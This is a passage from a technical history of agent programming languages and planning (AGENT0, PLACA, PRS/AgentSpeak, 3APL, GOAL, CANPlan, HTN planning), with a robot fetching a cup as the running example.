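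Munindar Singh raised a different problem in 1992, about a theorem connecting persistence with success. Suppose that an agent has a persistent goal p, that its beliefs about p are always correct, and that it never comes to believe that p is impossible. Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent keeps an unachieved goal for ever. The agent must therefore drop the goal at some point, which it can do only when it believes p. Since its beliefs about p are correct, p must then be true. The proof is valid, but it doesn't require the agent to do anything. If a robot standing still in the living room met the premises, the theorem would imply that it eventually gets the cup, without explaining how. To build an agent, a programmer also needs a mechanism that leads from the commitment to an action.

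### AGENT0

Yoav Shoham of Stanford University proposed such a mechanism. He called his approach agent-oriented programming and the first language for it AGENT0. A programmer describes each agent by what it believes, what it can do and what it is committed to, and agents affect one another by sending messages. Shoham was wary of using mental terms for programs. One can describe a light switch as an obliging agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but this tells us nothing new about switches. He thought that calling part of a program a "belief" was justified only if there was a precise theory of belief, the part obeyed that theory, and the theory helped someone analyse or design the program.

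Shoham's theory has three basic notions: belief, capability and obligation, which he also calls "commitment". Every statement includes a time. He writes OBL for one agent's obligation to another, and defines a decision as an agent's obligation to itself. Agents commit only to what they believe they can do and will do. A commitment lasts until the other party releases the agent or the agent realizes that it can no longer keep it. An agent can cancel its own decisions freely, but not its obligations to others. It always knows what it is committed to, though Shoham does not assume that the agent it is committed to also knows.

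AGENT0 stores an agent's beliefs, capabilities and commitments in three databases. A belief is a plain fact with a time, such as "the robot is holding the cup at 10:05". It can't contain "and" or "or", which keeps contradictions easy to check for. A capability pairs the name of an action with a condition on the agent's beliefs and commitments. In Shoham's example, a robot can rotate its wheelbase at a given time unless it is committed to servicing the wheelbase at that time.

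Actions are either private or communicative. Private actions are whatever a particular agent can do, such as searching a database or moving an arm. Every agent has the same communicative actions: INFORM, REQUEST and UNREQUEST (which withdraws a request). An agent can also commit to refraining from an action, which prevents it from later committing to that action. It can also make a conditional commitment, under which it performs an action only if some condition holds when the time comes.

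Most of an AGENT0 program consists of commitment rules. This is one of Shoham's:

```
(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action)
        (B (now (myfriend ?a)))
        (?a ?action))
```

The first line matches an incoming message in which some agent, ?a, requests some action. The second is a condition on the agent's own state, here that it believes ?a is a friend. If both hold, the agent commits to ?a to do the action. The programmer writes only the conditions for making commitments. The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, makes them and carries them out. At each tick of a clock it goes through the same cycle:

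1. It adds to the beliefs whatever other agents have told it, and deletes any belief that this contradicts. AGENT0 agents are, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible".
2. It deletes commitments that a requester has withdrawn, and commitments to private actions whose capability conditions no longer hold.
3. It checks every commitment rule against the new messages and the current beliefs. If a rule matches, the agent is capable of the actions and it has no commitment to refrain from them, the interpreter adds the new commitments.
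4. It carries out every commitment whose time has come, after checking the conditions once more.

Shoham's main example is an airline program in which confirming a reservation means committing to issue a boarding pass an hour before the flight. A passenger, Smith, requests a pass for flight 354 and gets no answer, because the program has no rule for announcing its decisions. He has to ask separately whether the airline is committed to issuing the pass, and learns that it is not. When he then requests flight 293, a rule fires and commits the airline, but he again learns this only by asking.

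If a change in an agent's beliefs makes an action impossible, the interpreter deletes the agent's commitment to it. Shoham recommends that programmers write a rule to notify the agent that was counting on the action, but the language doesn't enforce this.

### Fetching the cup in AGENT0

AGENT0 agents can commit only to primitive actions, which Shoham defines as those the agent can execute directly. An agent therefore can't commit, he writes, to bringing about any condition that would require "some sort of planning". The logic behind the programming language doesn't have this restriction. Obligations in the logic are always to facts, so a robot could be obliged at time 5 to the door being open at time 8, whatever it had to do to open it.

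Shoham gives no separate reason for the restriction. He calls AGENT0 as a whole an extreme simplification, and says he wanted a simple interpreter first because nobody would learn the strengths and weaknesses of the approach without writing actual programs. In a later chapter, *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*, he adds that goals and plans are important but complex notions, and not necessarily the most primitive ones. The restriction also suits the interpreter, which looks up actions and runs them on time but cannot search for a sequence of steps.

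The robot can commit to "fetch the cup" if a programmer has listed "fetch" as a private action in its capability database. The robot then records the commitment as one entry, such as "to the user: fetch the cup at 10:00". The user can learn from this entry when the routine will start, but not which way the robot will go.

If the database lists only "go", "open", "move", "grasp" and "hand over", a request for "fetch" fails the capability check under a rule like the one about friends, and the user hears nothing unless another rule sends a refusal. The user could instead send six requests, one for each step and each with its own time. But the interpreter's third step requires the robot to be capable of an action at the moment it commits to it. If the entry for "grasp" requires the robot to believe it is at the kitchen table, the robot can't accept that request while it is still in the living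 room. STRIPS would have relied on "go" to put the robot at the table by then, but AGENT0 doesn't derive beliefs about the future from the robot's other commitments.

The user can get around this with a capability entry that has no such condition and a request of the form "at 10:04, if you believe you are at the table, grasp the cup". The robot will then accept all six requests, but together they don't form a plan. If the door is locked, the interpreter will not try the passage, and at 10:04 the robot will do nothing because it doesn't believe it is at the table.

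A programmer could also write a commitment rule that matches the word "fetch" and commits the robot to all six steps. Shoham's definition of the language allows this, though his running version permitted only one action per rule, "for no good reason". So AGENT0 as defined can handle composite requests, as long as a person has worked out the steps beforehand, but each rule always breaks the goal down in the same way.

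An agent that sends a request must also know the names of the other agent's actions. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) faced this requirement in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* when they wrote an AGENT0 program for an agent that sells oranges. To make a counter-offer, the seller has to request an action from the buyer in the exact form that the buyer's program recognizes.

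### PLACA: accepting a goal first and planning later

S. Rebecca Thomas, also at Stanford, removed the restriction in her 1993 doctoral thesis with a language called PLACA, for "Planning Communicating Agents". *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multi-agent systems, describes PLACA as a response to one severe drawback of AGENT0, whose agents could neither plan nor ask one another for things by naming a goal. *The Placa Agent Programming Language* (Thomas, 1995) assumes that every agent has at least elementary planning abilities, so one agent can make a high-level request of another without regard to how the other will carry it out.

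PLACA adds a list of intentions and a list of plans to the agent's state. As Mascardi and colleagues describe it, an agent adopts an intention much as an AGENT0 agent makes a commitment, and a separate plan generator produces a plan to fulfil the intention. If a plan isn't working, the agent can change it. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes the plans as sequences of actions and any necessary subgoals.

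The slides give an example of a PLACA rule. Someone asks the agent to have a document photocopied. If the agent can achieve this, and doesn't believe that it is busy shelving books or that the person is a VIP (who presumably gets faster service under another rule), it adopts the intention that the document be copied by 5 p.m. It also tells the person that it has this intention. A rule for the cup could follow the same pattern:

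```
message:    user REQUESTs (10:15 (has user cup))
condition:  CAN-ACHIEVE (10:15 (has user cup))
change:     ADOPT (INTEND (10:15 (has user cup)))
reply:      INFORM user (now (INTEND (10:15 (has user cup))))
```

The request now names a condition and a time instead of an action, and the robot accepts it even though "fetch" is not on its list of things it can do. The plan generator then looks for steps, and it may choose the door or the stool. If it chooses the door and the robot finds the door locked, the robot keeps the intention, and the generator can produce a new plan that goes through the passage.

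| How the user asks | What the robot has accepted | What the user can know at that moment | What happens if the door is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT0, with "fetch" as a primitive action | One action at a set time | When the routine will start | Whatever the programmer of the routine provided for |
| AGENT0, with six separate requests | Six actions, each with its own time | Every step and the route, because the user chose them | The robot skips the steps whose conditions fail, and the user gets no cup |
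| PLACA, with the goal "the user has the cup" | A condition to bring about by 10:15 | The goal and the deadline | The robot can plan again and move the stool |

Unlike Smith, the PLACA user gets a prompt acknowledgement and has a better chance of getting the cup. But the acknowledgement adds no information to the request. The user can't yet find out which route the robot will take, because it hasn't chosen one. The user could at least work out which steps every plan must include and which only some plans would.

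Shoham had described this difference when he compared his logic with Cohen and Levesque's, as the difference between deciding to act and deciding to pursue a goal. An agent that has decided to act fulfills its commitment by doing the action, even if the action achieves nothing. If it can't do the action, the commitment lapses. An agent that has decided to pursue a goal may try anything that would achieve it, which makes it more useful to someone who cares only about the result, but harder to predict for someone who also wants the vase to stay intact. In PLACA, the user could add "and the vase is unbroken" to the goal, but would have to think of it before knowing that moving the stool was an option. With six AGENT0 requests, the user would have had to type "move the stool", which might have reminded them of the vase.

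PLACA did not become widely used, according to *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of agents that combine planning with beliefs, desires and intentions. The survey describes a large class of agent languages in which a goal is something to do. The agent carries out a plan that a programmer wrote in advance, and assumes it has achieved the goal once the plan finishes. AgentSpeak and its relatives, which appeared a few years after PLACA, largely work this way.

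## Agents that fill in their plans while acting, 1987 to 2009

When Thomas published PLACA in 1993, critics had been attacking the idea of planning first and acting afterwards for several years. A planner works from a description of the world as it was when planning began. If the world keeps changing, the plan may be out of date before the planner finishes it.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had watched people use a photocopier whose help system assumed that they were following a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she gave the example of a canoeist planning a route through rapids. The canoeist may decide on the bank to keep left of a certain rock, but once in the water has to respond to the current. Suchman thought the plan helps the canoeist get into a good position to use their paddling skills, but does not determine what they do.

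Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT built Pengi, a program that played a video game without any plan. In the game, a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi kept track of things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and chose each move based on what was on the screen at that moment.

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots from layers of simple controllers that connected sensors to motors. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from office desks. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, whether or not the arm had been reaching for a can. Herbert could cope when people moved things around, but nobody could ask it for the cup on the kitchen table, because its one task was built into how its controllers were connected and its program had no way to accept a request.

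### Keeping a plan without following it blindly

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff argued that a program should store its chosen course of action, even though the world changes while the program is computing. Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which calculated the order in which aircraft should land. The wind could change during or after the calculation. If the system recalculated after every change, it might spend its time calculating when it should be instructing pilots, but if it never recalculated, it might keep giving instructions that no longer made sense. Like Bratman, Rao and Georgeff wanted the system to keep its current intention and reconsider only after a potentially significant change.

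How often an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its surroundings change. In simulations that Georgeff published with David Kinny in 1991, agents that reconsidered often did better than those that rarely did when the world changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly. Rao and Georgeff's solution also assumes that the agent can recognize a significant change instantly.

Other designers split the slow and fast work between separate programs. In a typical three-layer robot of the 1990s, controllers at the bottom steered and avoided obstacles many times a second. A sequencer above them chose which controllers to run next, and a planner at the top could take minutes to plan a whole errand. In the cup example, the planner would choose the door, the sequencer would start the routine for opening it, and a controller would stop the wheels if a cat ran in front of the robot. In Erann Gat's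 version, ATLANTIS, the planner's output was advice, so the sequencer could depart from it.

*Planning in BDI agents* describes a similar arrangement for the robots at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. The planner produces one list of steps for the robot and another for the person working with it, and the robot speaks the person's steps aloud. The robot can also wait until the person has put an object within its reach. A robot with such a planner could ask the user to take the vase off the stool.

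### The Procedural Reasoning System

In the mid-1980s Georgeff and Amy Lansky had begun work on the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, at SRI International, the institute that had built Shakey. PRS was one of the first programs to put Bratman's account of belief, desire and intention into practice, and people call its descendants BDI agents. A PRS agent has a plan library, a collection of plans written by a programmer. It picks a plan from the library for its goal, starts on it, and picks plans for the subgoals as it reaches them, instead of working out a complete plan before starting.

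In *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe a three-stage cycle. The agent first takes in new goals and facts. It then either picks a plan for a goal or carries out one step of a plan it has already picked. Finally, it notifies any plan that is waiting for a condition to become true or relying on one to stay true. If a plan fails, the agent tries another that suits the same goal.

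A programmer can also give a PRS agent a condition to preserve while it pursues a goal. Under a "passive preserve", the agent abandons the goal if the condition becomes false. Under an "active preserve", it suspends the goal, tries to restore the condition, and then resumes the goal. For example, if someone shuts the kitchen door after a robot has opened it but before the robot gets through, an active preserve on "the door is open" would make the robot open it again. Neither kind would keep a vase from being broken, because PRS reacts only after the condition has become false.

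### Fetching the cup in AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small language that captures the main features of PRS and similar systems. Each plan has a trigger, which is usually the arrival of a goal, a context that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body of steps. Three plans are enough for the cup:

```
A:  +!has(user, cup) : in(cup, kitchen)
       <- !reach(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup).

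B:  +!reach(kitchen) : not locked(door)
       <- go(door); open(door); go(kitchen).

C:  +!reach(kitchen) : true
       <- go(passage); move(stool); go(kitchen).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context after it, and the body after the arrow. In a body, an exclamation mark indicates a subgoal, and everything else is a primitive action. B's context holds as long as the robot has no belief that the door is locked, so the robot can pick B without having checked the door.

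An intention in AgentSpeak(L) is a stack of plans. As Hindriks, de Boer and colleagues, in *A Formal Embedding of AgentSpeak(L) in 3APL*, explain, each plan in the stack is there to achieve the first subgoal of the plan beneath it. If the door turns out to be locked, the stack for the cup changes like this:

| What happens | The stack afterwards, with the top plan first |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the cup, and the agent picks A | A: !reach(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup) |
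| The agent comes to the subgoal. B and C both apply, and it picks B | B: go(door); open(door); go(kitchen)<br>A: !reach(kitchen); grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup) |
| The robot drives to the door | B: open(door); go(kitchen)<br>A: unchanged |
| The door is locked and "open" fails. The agent discards B and picks C | C: go(passage); move(stool); go(kitchen)<br>A: unchanged |
| The robot completes C and is in the kitchen | A: grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup) |
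| The robot completes A | Empty |

Whether an agent switches from B to C depends on the interpreter. Sardina and Padgham point out in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* that an agent in Rao's original language may drop the whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. PRS and many later systems keep the unused plans as backups, as in the table. In Jason, a widely used AgentSpeak interpreter, a failed goal produces its own event, and the programmer writes a plan to handle it. According to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), Jason also lets an agent update its beliefs from what it perceives, which AgentSpeak has no mechanism for.

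When the robot accepts the request, the stack contains only plan A, and "reach(kitchen)" doesn't specify the route. But anyone who has read the library knows that the robot has two ways of getting there, one of which involves moving the stool. A PLACA user couldn't have known this, because a plan generator can combine actions in ways that nobody has written down. This advantage shrinks as the library grows, since a plan with five subgoals and three plans for each allows 243 combinations.

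### An early step that makes a later one impossible

Now suppose that the door is unlocked but has a spring that pulls it shut. The agent picks B, and the robot opens the door and drives through. The door closes behind it. Plan B has succeeded, so the agent removes it from the stack and discards C, the backup. The robot grasps the cup and is ready to go back to the user, but the door is shut and the stool is still blocking the passage. Opening the door and moving the stool both require an empty hand, and the robot has no action for putting the cup down, so it is stuck in the kitchen.

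If the robot had moved the stool on the way in, it could have come back through the passage. Both routes looked equally good when the agent chose between them, because the contexts of B and C contain nothing about the return journey. When "go(user)" failed, the agent couldn't switch to C, because it had already driven through the door.

BDI agents are designed to make their choices as late as possible. According to Sardina and Padgham, designers assumed that an agent that does this and tries alternatives after failures will eventually succeed, if success is possible. This assumption is reasonable when a failed attempt leaves the world much as it was, as when a robot drives a short distance and finds a door locked.

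*Planning in BDI agents* lists four situations in which looking ahead is worthwhile: unnecessary steps may use up important resources, steps may be irreversible, acting may take longer than thinking, or steps may have unwanted side effects. The survey's example is a traveller who books the cheapest flight, lands at a remote airport and spends the hotel money on a taxi. The spring-loaded door example involves an irreversible step.

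### 3APL and GOAL

An AgentSpeak agent can add a plan to its stack or discard one, but it can't edit a plan that it has already adopted. Koen Hindriks and his colleagues at Utrecht University designed 3APL in the late 1990s with rules for doing this. One for the cup might be:

```
open(door); go(kitchen); X
    ←  locked(door)  |
go(passage); move(stool); go(kitchen); X
```

If the robot's remaining plan begins with the two steps in the first line, and the robot believes that the door is locked, it replaces them with the steps in the last line. X stands for the rest of the plan, which stays the same. The robot can therefore change its route as soon as the user calls out that the door is locked, without trying the handle. Another rule could replace "move(stool)" with a question to the user whenever the robot believes a vase is on the stool. These rules make the robot more flexible, but the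 plan it carries out may not be the one someone read and approved.

Hindriks and colleagues proved that 3APL can reproduce the behaviour of any AgentSpeak(L) agent. Almost any programming language can simulate any other, so they also required the translation to preserve the agent's structure.

The same group then designed GOAL, whose agents store beliefs and goals but no plans. A GOAL programmer writes rules for single actions, such as "if the goal is for the user to have the cup, and the robot is at the door and doesn't believe it is locked, then open the door". On each cycle the agent chooses one action that its rules allow. If the agent finds the door locked, it doesn't have to repair a plan. The rule for opening the door no longer applies, but the rules for the passage still do.

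GOAL resembles Pengi in choosing one action at a time, but a user can give a GOAL agent new goals and inspect its current ones. By default, the agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it. It doesn't commit to any steps, so nobody can look up what it will do after the current action. The programmer also has to prevent dithering. If the rules allow both "go to the door" and "go to the passage" wherever the robot is, it may drive back and forth between them. The spring-loaded door could trap a GOAL robot too, because under these rules it doesn't plan the return journey.

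### Goals to do and goals to bring about

Goals in GOAL are declarative, meaning that they describe states of the world the agent is meant to reach, while goals in AgentSpeak are procedural, meaning that they are tasks to carry out. AgentSpeak uses "has(user, cup)" in plan A only as a label for finding plans, although it reads like a description of a state. If the robot completes "hand_over(cup)" and the user drops the cup, the agent removes the intention as though it had succeeded.

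In 2002, Michael Winikoff and colleagues published CAN, a language that combines the two kinds of goal in one expression, Goal(s, P, f). The agent uses the procedure P to bring about s and gives up if f becomes true. In the cup example, s could be "the user has the cup", P the plans for fetching it, and f "the user has gone to bed". If the plans finish and the user still has no cup, the robot tries again. If someone else brings the cup first, the goal succeeds and the robot stops.

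An agent can keep retrying a goal for too long when that goal is only a means to another one. Sardina and Padgham imagine an agent that wants to quench its thirst and has the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent might wait indefinitely for more soda. In their revised language, the agent drops the subgoal and buys the water, because this is another way to achieve the main goal. They also proved that if an agent starts with no goals it believes achieved or impossible, it will have none at the end of any cycle. Cohen and Levesque allowed an agent to drop a persistent goal under the same conditions. The proof is about the agent's beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes the user has the cup will still drop the goal.

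### Asking for lookahead in CANPlan

Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006), in *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, added planning to CAN and called the result CANPlan. A programmer can write Plan(P) around any part of a program where the agent should look ahead before it acts. The rule for carrying out Plan(P) is roughly:

```
if    P can take a step that leaves P′ still to do
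and   some sequence of further steps would complete P′
then  take that step and continue with Plan(P′)
```

The agent checks the second condition by simulating the plans in its library, using STRIPS-like descriptions of its actions. This search is a form of task-network planning, in which a planner uses stored methods to break tasks down until only primitive actions remain. Unlike the ordinary BDI cycle, the search can undo a choice, because the agent hasn't acted yet.

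With Plan around the whole errand, the agent first simulates B and finds that the robot would get stuck in the kitchen, then simulates C and finds that the errand would succeed. Either route passes if Plan is only around "reach(kitchen)", because the simulation ends once the robot is in the kitchen. The programmer therefore has to know roughly where the trouble will arise to put Plan in the right place.

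CANPlan guarantees that the agent takes a step inside Plan only if its own descriptions imply that it can finish from there. CANPlan assumes that actions always succeed, and its simulation leaves out changes that other people might make. If the description of driving through the door omits the spring, the simulated door stays open and the agent may choose B after all. The agent also can't invent a new kind of plan, such as propping the door open, because it searches only its library. CANPlan turns off its failure handling during planning, so a simulated plan can't rely on trying something else after a failure.

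In this example, looking ahead is worse for the vase, because it leads the agent to choose C, which will get the user the cup but moves the stool. If the programmer added the vase to the description of "move" and tested at the end of the errand that the vase was unbroken, neither route would pass. Sardina and Padgham's later version makes a planning goal fail when it has no solution, so the robot would give up before leaving the living room. It could tell the user why if the programmer had written a plan for that.

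### Other ways of adding a planner

Some designers let their agents create plans that weren't in the library. In Propice-plan, which Olivier Despouys and François Ingrand built on PRS in 1999, one part of the program uses spare time to simulate what the agent is about to do. In their blast-furnace example, the system was sometimes idle for hours between tasks. If the simulation reaches a goal for which no plan applies, the program tries to make one applicable by inserting an extra plan. It builds a new plan from scratch only if this fails.

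Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's AgentSpeak(PL) also treats planning as a last resort, but it can save the results. When every library plan for a declarative goal has failed, the agent translates its beliefs and plans into a STRIPS problem and runs a planner. It can then add the new plan to its library, which may eventually contain plans that no person has written or read. Each added plan has a computed context, which is meant to prevent the agent from using the plan in situations where it couldn't finish it.

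X-BDI, which Michael Móra and colleagues published in 1999, plans before it commits. It looks for plans to achieve different combinations of the agent's desires and adopts the largest combination that has a plan. A robot using X-BDI would accept the request for the cup only after finding a complete plan, so it could tell the user the route when it agreed. But the number of combinations doubles with each new desire, and the original version was very inefficient.

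The usual reason for not planning is speed. *Planning in BDI agents* reports a 2004 comparison in which de Silva and Lin Padgham ran JACK, a commercial BDI system, and JSHOP, a task-network planner, on the same problems. In an unchanging environment, JACK's search time grew linearly with problem size, while JSHOP's grew polynomially. They tested only one system of each type, so the result may not hold for others.

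### BDI languages and language models

A few recent projects have connected these languages to language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI cycle but uses ordinary sentences for beliefs and for the contexts of plans. NatBDI determines which plans apply by using a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. If the robot believed "the handle won't turn", the model might rule out a plan for an unlocked door. AgentSpeak couldn't do this without a rule connecting that belief to the plan's context. The model could also get this wrong. As long as a person writes the plans, people can still read in advance what the robot might do.

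*astra-langchain4j* (2026) adds language model calls to ASTRA, an existing agent language, and reports little earlier work of this kind. The closest it found was a proposal, not yet implemented, to use language models for planning and for revising rules in another agent platform, JadexV. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes its idea of autonomy from Shoham and the BDI languages. It proposes that programmers write explicit contracts for how an agent may use that autonomy, including when a language model makes the decisions. A contract for the household robot could let the model choose a route but require the user's permission before the robot moves any furniture.

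## Two formal accounts of composite actions: task networks and Golog, 1994 to 1997

In AgentSpeak, which primitive actions make up "fetch" depends partly on what happens while the robot is doing it. In the 1990s two research groups wanted to specify in advance exactly which sequences of primitive actions count as doing a composite action from a given starting state. At the University of Maryland, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau did this for hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the kind of planning with stored methods that CANPlan later used. At the University of Toronto, Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and their colleagues designed Golog, a language in which a composite action is a program.

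### From NOAH to a definition

HTN planning goes back to NOAH, a program that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1975. NOAH began with a plan of one step and replaced each step with more detailed ones. It kept the coarser versions, so it could give a human apprentice large steps or small ones, depending on what the apprentice already knew how to do. It also left steps unordered until procedures called critics found a reason to order them, for example that one step would undo something another step needed.

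Many later planners worked in a similar way, but nobody had defined clearly what such a planner was supposed to find. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, supplied a definition. They distinguish three kinds of task:

- A primitive task is an action with preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS.
- A goal task is a condition to bring about, such as having a house.
- A compound task is an activity made up of other tasks, such as building a house.

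Someone who buys a house achieves the goal task of having a house but hasn't carried out the compound task of building one. A round trip to New York is also a compound task, and it would be hard to state as a goal because the traveller ends up back at the start. "Fetch the cup" could be either kind of task, just as a goal in an agent language can be declarative or procedural. Here it will be a compound task.

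A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on them. A constraint can put one task before another, or require a fact to be true just before a task, just after it, or throughout the time between two tasks. A method is a pair (t, d), which means that one way to do the task t is to carry out the network d. Three methods are enough for the cup:

```
m-door:      fetch(c)    →  go(door); open(door); collect(c)
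m-passage:   fetch(c)    →  go(passage); move(stool); collect(c)
m-collect:   collect(c)  →  go(kitchen); grasp(c); go(user); hand_over(c)
```

"Fetch" and "collect" are compound tasks, and the others are primitive. The planner starts from the request and applies one method at a time:

```
fetch(cup)
  ⇒ go(door); open(door); collect(cup)                        by m-door
  ⇒ go(door); open(door); go(kitchen);
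    grasp(cup); go(user); hand_over(cup)                      by m-collect
```

No compound tasks remain, so the planner checks whether each action's preconditions would hold when it was executed. If the starting state includes a locked door, the check fails at "open(door)". The planner then goes back and applies m-passage, which gives the route past the vase.

Erol and colleagues define the solutions of a network d in stages:

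```
sol₁(d)     =  the executable orderings of d that satisfy its constraints,
               if all its tasks are primitive; otherwise nothing
solₙ₊₁(d)   =  solₙ(d), together with solₙ(d′) for every network d′
               that one application of a method produces from d
sol(d)      =  everything that appears at any stage
```

For "fetch(cup)", the first two stages are empty. If the door is unlocked, both routes appear at the third stage, and later stages add nothing. These two sequences are the refinements of "fetch(cup)".

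### A compound task is only a name

In this definition, only primitive tasks change the state. *HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for a common input language for HTN planners, describes a compound task as a name without preconditions or effects. The name "fetch" does not imply that the user will end up with the cup. If a programmer wrote a method for "fetch" in which the robot drops the cup in a bin, the planner would accept it as a way to carry out the task.

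Earlier planners had let programmers attach effects to compound tasks. NONLIN, which Austin Tate wrote in 1977, treated these effects as holding afterwards even if no primitive task had brought them about. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, explain why this doesn't work. Two compound tasks, such as "fetch" and "tidy up", can decompose into the same sequence of actions. If they have different effects attached, the planner will predict different results from the same actions, depending on which task the actions came from. In the 1994 definition, a programmer who wants "fetch" to leave the user with the cup can write this as a constraint, and the planner rejects any decomposition that doesn't satisfy it.

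The results of a compound task also depend on what else the agent is doing. How much money someone has left after a trip to New York depends on whether they flew or took the train, but also on how many nightclubs they visited. (Later researchers worked out how to compute effects for compound tasks from their methods.)

As a result, programmers can create compound tasks by accident. Höller and colleagues note that in SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, any task that appears in a method and isn't defined as an action counts as compound. If the programmer forgets to define "grasp" as an action, SHOP treats it as a compound task with no methods and doesn't report an error. HDDL therefore requires programmers to declare their compound tasks.

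### What the methods rule out

In STRIPS, any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution, whereas an HTN planner accepts a sequence only if the methods generate it. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be in New York and could drive there, but has no driver's licence. A STRIPS planner with the right operators might plan for this person to take driving lessons first. In an HTN planner, the programmer can write a method for driving that applies only if the person already has a licence, and the planner won't plan the lessons.

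Suppose the household robot can also perform "take(key)" and "unlock(door)". If the door is locked, a STRIPS planner might plan to take the key, unlock the door and leave the vase alone. The HTN planner will plan to move the stool, because none of its methods for fetching uses a key.

The same restriction can protect the vase. If the programmer deletes m-passage, the robot will never move the stool to fetch something, even though "move" remains in its action set for other jobs. This is stricter than leaving the choice to a planner that knows nothing about vases. But it only restricts which actions appear in the plan. It wouldn't help if the robot knocked the stool over while driving past, or if the user also asked it to vacuum the passage and the vacuuming method included moving the stool.

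### More than an efficient way to search

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning can express more than STRIPS. Some researchers had dismissed compound tasks as an "efficiency hack", a way of giving a STRIPS planner hints about where to search. The proof treats each plan as a string of symbols and compares the sets of plans that the two kinds of planner can define. With a fixed, finite list of possible facts, a STRIPS problem has finitely many states, so its set of solutions is always a regular language, the kind of set that a machine with finite memory can recognize. HTN methods can imitate the rules of a context-free grammar, which can also describe nested structures.

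For example, a compound task "use plates" could have two methods. One does nothing, and the other is "take out a plate; use plates; put back a plate". The task's solutions are all the sequences in which the robot takes out some number of plates and then puts back the same number. A STRIPS planner can't define this set if the number has no upper limit, because it would have to keep count with a finite list of facts.

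A simpler case is knocking on a door exactly three times. Höller, Behnke and colleagues show in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* that when a STRIPS action without conditional effects is done twice in a row, the second time doesn't change the state. So if three knocks reach the goal, one knock does too. A method, however, can require three knocks by listing them.

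### An undecidable question

This extra power makes it harder to find out whether a task has any plan at all. Erol and colleagues proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every HTN problem, even when there are finitely many states and every method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order. The proof uses a known result about grammars: no program can always tell whether two context-free grammars have a string in common. It turns that question into a planning problem. Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, compare the construction to the teeth of a zipper:

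1. Take two grammars and turn each rule into a method. Decomposing the first grammar's start symbol, now a compound task, produces any string of the first grammar, and likewise for the second.
2. Ask the planner to carry out both start tasks, with no constraint on the order between them, so that it can interleave their actions.
3. Each letter becomes two actions. The first grammar's "a" is possible only on the first grammar's turn. It records an "a" and passes the turn to the second grammar.
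4. The second grammar's "a" is possible only on its own turn and only if the record is an "a". It erases the record and passes the turn back.
5. Add a final action that is possible only when it is the first grammar's turn again.

The two strings must now match letter by letter, so a plan exists exactly when the grammars share a string. A program that could always decide whether a plan exists could also always decide whether two such grammars share a string, which no program can do.

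This can happen even with finitely many states. A STRIPS plan never needs to visit the same state twice, because the planner can cut the actions between the two visits. That leaves only finitely many plans to consider. In an HTN problem, the planner can't always cut those actions, because they may be part of a task that the agent has to carry out. A planner that tries ever longer decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there isn't.

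The construction needs tasks that can contain themselves and tasks whose steps can interleave. If either is ruled out, the problem becomes decidable. The table gives the results for problems without variables, from hardest to easiest. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for solutions of exponential length.

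| What the planner has to deal with | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Any methods | Undecidable |
| Any methods, but the planner may insert extra actions | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Every network in a fixed order | At most exponential time, and at least as hard as PSPACE |
| At most one non-primitive task in each network, in a fixed place | PSPACE-complete, the same as STRIPS |
| Only primitive tasks | NP-complete, or easy if their order is fixed too |

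The methods for the cup avoid the difficulty in two ways, since "fetch" never contains itself and all the steps come in a fixed order. Erol and colleagues mention manufacturing as another area where tasks don't contain themselves, because workers make the components first and then assemble them.

### Letting the planner add actions

The second row of the table comes from a line of work that Geier and Bercher began in 2011. They wanted to answer a common criticism of HTN planning, that an agent can't respond to situations the writer of its methods didn't foresee. In their version, the planner still has to decompose the original task, but it may also insert primitive actions anywhere in the plan. A robot facing a locked door could then add "take(key)" and "unlock(door)" to m-door.

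They proved that with insertion a program can always decide whether a plan exists. If a compound task appears inside itself somewhere in a decomposition, the planner can cut out the stretch between the two appearances and insert whatever actions the plan still needs. It therefore never has to consider decompositions in which a task contains itself. If any solution exists, then one exists with at most

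b^|C| × (2^|L| + 1)

tasks, where b is the size of the largest network in a method, |C| the number of compound tasks and |L| the number of facts. For the cup, with b = 4, two compound tasks and ten facts, the limit is 16,400. That is far longer than any sensible plan, but it is finite, so the search must end. Alford and colleagues later established the exact complexity in the table.

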